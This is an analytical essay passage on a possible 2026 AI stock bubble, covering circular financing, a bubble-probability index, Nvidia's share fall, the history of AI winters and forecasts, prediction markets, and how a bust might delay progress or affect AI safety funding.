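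Debt is more dangerous when the financing is circular. A chipmaker invests in an AI company or a data centre operator, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise, its shares rise with them, and it can afford to invest in more customers. But if the chipmaker stops investing, its customers buy fewer chips, its sales fall, and it has less to invest.

Prices could also fall steeply without irrational speculation. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, reports European Central Bank research concluding that a correction could be severe whether today's valuations are rational or speculative. When a share price depends mostly on large profits expected many years away, even a sensible investor must value the share much lower if those profits start to look less likely.

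Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge estimated a 97 percent probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. Wilkins (2026) describes their method in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. They used an LLM to read about 796,000 Economist articles, going back to 1843, and identify the roughly 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets. The LLM scored these for signs of speculation, including the intensity of the stories told about it. The economists combined the scores into an index, using three statistical models that weighted them differently, and checked the index against 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

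Only one of the three models, a dynamic factor model, gave 97 percent. It assumes that one hidden quantity, here the level of speculation, makes many noisy measures rise and fall together, and it estimates that quantity from their common movement. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) that the same model gave 92 percent at the peak of the internet bubble in 2000. The other two models put the current probability at about 40 percent. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) adds that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash. London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), nevertheless advises business leaders to prepare for one.

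The economists also warn that financial journalists habitually "cry wolf". On average, press coverage implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but a crash followed only 5.7 percent of the time. The useful signal is therefore a rise in alarm above its usual level. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that the index detected 74 percent of past bubble periods, but this rate does not measure how often the index rose when there was no bubble. The three models' estimates range from 40 to 97 percent, so a headline giving that range would be fairer than one giving only the highest figure.

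### The fall in share prices and the reply from demand

Share prices were already falling by the time the study received attention. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that between 6 October and 20 November Nvidia fell 47.5 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent. Doubts about AI spending were one cause, but Nvidia had also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a personal scandal, regulators were investigating its accounting, and voters in the midterm elections had backed bans on new data centres. Nvidia fell almost another 8 percent on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late.

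Whether a bubble has burst depends on how large a fall in prices the definition requires. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing a group of companies, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and saying the bubble has burst if their shares fall by a set percentage and stay down for a set time. Nvidia's loss would meet most thresholds, but two months is not long. For now, the bubble warnings have a better record than the predictions of a stall.

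People who doubt the warnings point to demand. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. The company also raised its forecast for 2027. The makers of Lisp machines did not have such strong demand in 1987. But Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending, and some of those companies have received money from Nvidia. Strong chip sales don't show whether the buyers will earn their money back.

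Supporters of technology shares also point to long-run returns. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesnt equate with bubbles* cites a yearbook in which technology investments returned 14.1 percent a year over 29 years, against 10.0 percent for the American market as a whole. Even someone who bought at the peak in March 2000 would now, 26 years later, be ahead of the market. This may reassure a patient saver, but it does not help an AI company that needs new money next year.

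The crash in chipmakers' shares did not prevent Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, from raising money. On 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off, it sold shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, worth about $81 billion according to the Associated Press. The shares fell 8.5 percent to $88.91 the next day and were below the offer price within a week. By 4 December, Fortune reported, they were about 45 percent above it.

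The benefits to the rest of the economy are harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the effect of the stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". So far the boom has helped the economy mainly through the spending. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the best agents of late 2025 could complete almost none of the freelance projects. Weak figures now therefore do not rule out large gains later, but investors have already paid for those gains.

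The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when share prices fall, has made a dated forecast that is easier to check than most of the others. In the discussion that 龙玥 summarises, he says that the return on new investment at the large cloud computing companies peaked in 2024 and has been falling quickly. He predicts that if the trend continues, by the middle of 2027 even the best-placed of them will earn less on new projects than the money costs them.

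### Who pays now

In 1973 AI research depended on a few government agencies, and in 1987 American research still depended heavily on DARPA, so a single official could do it great damage. No official has that power today because the money comes from customers, shareholders, lenders, and technology companies with large profits in other businesses. The amounts are also far larger. Anthropic raised about eighty times as much in one share sale as DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent in ten years, before adjusting for inflation.

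Having more funders protects the field if one person changes their mind, but less so if all the funders lose confidence together. An AI company that is losing money today needs investors to stay confident, and their confidence depends partly on Nvidia's share price, whereas the Pentagon's research budget in 1973 did not depend on the share price of a computer company. The losses would also spread further. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) welcomes the fall in prices because he thinks the boom has directed money to the wrong places, but he notes that pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers with index funds will all bear part of the loss.

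A funding cut has not yet followed the fall in share prices. If one comes, Nvidia's investments in its own customers are a likely place for it to start. In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, was expected to curb those investments. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang, who led the company when it made them.

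## Do past AI winters give reason to expect slow progress now?

A fall in AI share prices does not by itself delay the technology, and neither did the collapse of the Lisp machine makers. Sceptics who expect slow progress therefore need another argument, and they have drawn several from the field's history. These arguments are usually about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching humans at most work.

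### The record of failed forecasts

One objection is that AI researchers have been wrong before. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes this as the view that AI has been "prone to repeated over-hype" and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic. To test this view, Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many forecasts to their original sources.

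Early AI forecasts have a poor record. Herbert Simon's failed, and so did those of the British mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994, give or take ten years.

But Muehlhauser found little evidence of repeated hype about human-level AI. That hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. The collection of published forecasts he examined includes only three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Few people had based forecasts of human-level AI on expert systems, so the failure of those systems is weak evidence about such forecasts.

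Researchers also disagreed in the early years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. John Pierce, who later chaired the committee on machine translation, heard Marvin Minsky's hopes for the computers of 1961 and asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics like Pierce after forty hours of study, though he admits he cannot know.

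More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* finds that progress was faster than the researchers predicted in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, respondents to a 2022 survey that repeated the questions expected AI to be able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, although it had already done so in 2021.

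Optimists can overstate their record too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain have a "surprisingly good track record". It cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted human-level AI by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. It also cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who said in about 2000 that it would come in the late 2020s. That date has not arrived, so for now their predictions can be judged only by how well they match current forecasts.

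The AI Futures Project has moved its own forecasts in both directions. Between April and December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years. Then, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026 the group judged, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published the year before. So only a small discount to the group's forecast was justified in this case.

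We may never learn from the older record how large a discount to apply. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts of ten years or more on all subjects and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because most were too vague to score. This is a good reason to give AI timelines a wide margin of error, toward both earlier and later dates.

### Do winters recur?

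A second argument is that AI booms end in winters, so this one will too. William Eden, who expects another winter, wrote that "we are in a classic bubble scenario". Grunewald (2023) sets out Eden's case and replies to it in *The prospect of an AI winter*.

By the usual count, two AI winters have begun in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, a rough base rate of one every 35 years. If a winter is equally likely to begin in any year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − e^(−10 × 2/70), or about 25 percent. If Haigh is right that there was no first winter, only the winter of 1987 counts, and the chance is 1 − e^(−10/70), or about 13 percent.

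Neither figure is very reliable. With only two winters to count, a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the ten-year chance runs from about 5 to 59 percent. The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful, because a winter can only follow a boom. If we count booms instead of years, two out of two ended in a winter, or one out of two if the 1970s are not counted as a winter.

In March 2023 Erich Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 percent, lower than either base rate calculated above for a seven-year period (about 18 or 10 percent). He defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide investment in AI. Nobody has shown that American funding in the 1970s would meet this strict test, so a forecaster who adopts his definition should be wary of counting that decade as a winter.

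His main reply to Eden is that the earlier winters came from a failure to produce impressive results. If AI had worked well, he argues, investors would have paid for it even during a recession, and today's systems do work. This is probably the best answer to the argument that winters will recur because they have before, although DARPA cut AI funding in 1987 while getting useful results in speech recognition. He also points out that disappointment doesn't always lead to funding cuts. Driverless cars missed their promised dates, yet companies developing them raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade.

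Grunewald also wrote that a winter might start if OpenAI trained GPT-5 with far more computing power and the model turned out "not to be that impressive". GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, but investment continued.

Other people give much higher odds. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* thought it at least 80 percent likely that AI investment and share prices would fall sharply within five years and stay down for at least three months. The commenter called this "an AI winter", but a three-month slump would be far shorter than either of the usual examples.

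### What forecasting sites measure

On prediction markets, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Several markets cover an AI bust, but their definitions of a bust differ so much that their odds aren't comparable.

Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* requires at least three of six events within a 90-day window:

- Nvidia's shares close 50 percent below their peak.
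- A fund of chipmakers' shares closes 40 percent below its peak.
- The shares of one of five other hardware suppliers close 50 percent below their peak.
- The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company buys OpenAI.

In August 2026 traders gave the bet a 12 percent chance of paying out by the end of the year. The autumn sell-off then brought Nvidia's shares close to meeting the first condition. All six conditions concern companies and prices, so the bet could pay out even if governments and firms were spending more than ever on research.

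*Will the AI bubble pop by X date?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, resolves yes if a fund of seven large technology companies falls at least 35 percent within ten trading days. A slower decline would not count, however deep. In May 2026 the odds were 20 percent by the end of 2026 and 41 percent by the end of 2027. Another Manifold question, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, resolves yes if governments, companies or saboteurs act to hold AI back and capabilities stop advancing for at least twelve months. In September 2025 the odds were 24 percent, for a period ending in 2031.

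*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17 percent. Remmelt, who bet on the crash, had earlier offered odds of 12.5 percent. He described those odds as far outside the consensus on a Metaculus question about an AI "bust or winter", but noted that the question's criteria were much stricter than his own idea of a crash. Grunewald's definition is closer to a winter than the definitions used in any of these markets, but his 5 percent is one person's judgement from 2023.

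### What happens to progress if the money stops

The third argument is that AI improves because companies keep spending more on it, so a bust would delay further progress. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped* writes that a bust could leave "an economic bottleneck to training new models" even if human-level AI were technically close.

A rough calculation shows how long the delay might be. Forecasters often measure progress in effective computing power, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A lab can increase it by spending more, getting more computation per dollar, or finding algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The yearly growth factors in this table are illustrative assumptions.

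| Scenario | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| Spending stops growing | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Algorithmic progress slows too | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

On these assumptions, progress continues even if spending never grows again. A sudden fall in spending matters less than a long pause in growth. Halving the budget at the start, which is roughly Grunewald's definition of a winter, delays the thousandfold gain by only about six months in the second scenario and eleven in the third. If growth in all three factors returned to normal after six years, the traditional length of a winter, the gain in the third scenario would take about seven years, a delay of roughly four.

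The largest uncertainty is how far a funding cut would slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could keep thinking of new algorithms without much money, but they need chips to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the main constraint and that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Under these assumptions, a lab needs ever more computing power for experiments to keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, halving the growth rate of computing power would eventually halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

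Applied to the table, this rule gives slower progress than the third scenario. Algorithms would improve only about 1.34-fold a year, and the thousandfold gain would take about eleven years.

Parker Whitfill and his colleagues applied their model to AI agents' "time horizon", the length of software tasks that agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model used OpenAI's projections, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years, because more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

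The researchers also checked whether time horizon rises steadily with computing power when the algorithms stay the same. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. This supports one part of the argument, but it does not test the more important assumption that a shortage of chips would slow the search for better algorithms.

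*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR, which tests what AI agents can do. Kwa assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, which lets people concentrate on the rest. When AI does half of the tasks, there are twice as many people for each remaining one, and when it does 99 percent, there are a hundred times as many. Computing power grows more slowly after 2029 in the model, but AI still automates 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. Kwa spent about fifteen hours on the work and calls his inputs "educated guesses".

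The two models differ on whether chips or researchers limit progress. If AI can soon do most of the research without many more chips, a later bust would cause less delay than an early one. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI or progress "hits a wall". A shortage of money alone would not be enough to create such a wall. Growth in computing power and staff would have to slow in about 2030, with no breakthrough in the design of AI systems and nothing new worth spending on.

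Neither model includes an actual bust, since computing power keeps growing in both. Other forecasts also leave one out. The AI Futures Project assumes that computing power and staff grow more slowly the further ahead it looks, and its model can include a slowdown in data centre construction. But the dates it has published since mid-2026 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The first chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reports surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, assuming no major disruption to science. A reader who thinks a bust is likely should therefore expect later dates than these forecasts give.

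Spending growth may also slow without a winter. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected yearly investment in AI companies to rise from $634 billion in 2025 to $1.91 trillion in 2032, according to figures listed beside Anthony's question about an "AI winter index". That is about 17 percent growth a year, compared with the 150 percent in the first row of the table. Total investment differs from spending on computing power for research, but the gap between the growth rates is large.

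### What a crash would leave behind

Chips would still be usable after a market crash. A company that already owns them mainly has to pay for electricity and maintenance, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion expects the big technology companies to keep theirs running. If a data centre operator goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell or rent out its chips. One of Polymarket's signs of a burst bubble is an H100 renting for $1 an hour, which would make computing cheaper for a laboratory that still had money.

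Data centre projects also take years. One participant in an exchange on the newsletter of Todd, a writer on careers and AI, argued that a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to affect AI, and that new advances could bring investors back in the meantime. This argument persuaded another participant that falling investment and slowing progress were less likely to reinforce each other than they had thought. A third still expected a bust to delay AI much more than the dot-com crash delayed the internet. Such a delay is plausible if each new generation of AI needs far more computing power than the last, because the old chips would keep existing systems running but might not be enough to train their successors.

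### Would a bust help safety work?

Some people who worry about advanced AI would welcome a winter because it would give them more time to make AI safe. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the extra time might be limited. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build human-level AI, and a shortage of money would not change that goal. It might only delay human-level AI from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would still be valuable, and is more than most of the scenarios above would provide. But the post warns that people working on safety could have less credibility in those years.

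AI safety organisations might also have less money. In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Benjamin Todd describes how a crash could force them to cut projects, which would hurt morale, cause quarrels and attract hostile press coverage. He expects this harm to be partly offset, because AI timelines would probably be getting longer at the same time, making the danger less immediate.

That compensation depends on the crash slowing AI. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht is confident that the core investments in AI progress would survive. He worries more about politics. Many AI experts earned policymakers' trust by correctly predicting faster progress than others expected, and they could lose it as soon as policymakers decided a bubble had burst. Safety advocates would then have less influence over a technology that was still advancing quickly.

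Remmelt sees the same moment as an opportunity. He promised to give any winnings from his bet to organisers "who can act fast to restrict the weakened AI corps". His plan relies on the companies losing political influence faster than their critics, but Leicht fears the critics will lose theirs first.

Forecasters might also refuse to learn from a bust. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expects some of them to explain away a failed prediction, for example by claiming that safety measures had held AI back. One commenter argues that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI this decade would justify the current effort to make it go well. That argument could still hold if transformative AI came to look much less likely, but it assumes that the effort reduces the danger, and someone in the same thread objects that some of it makes things worse.
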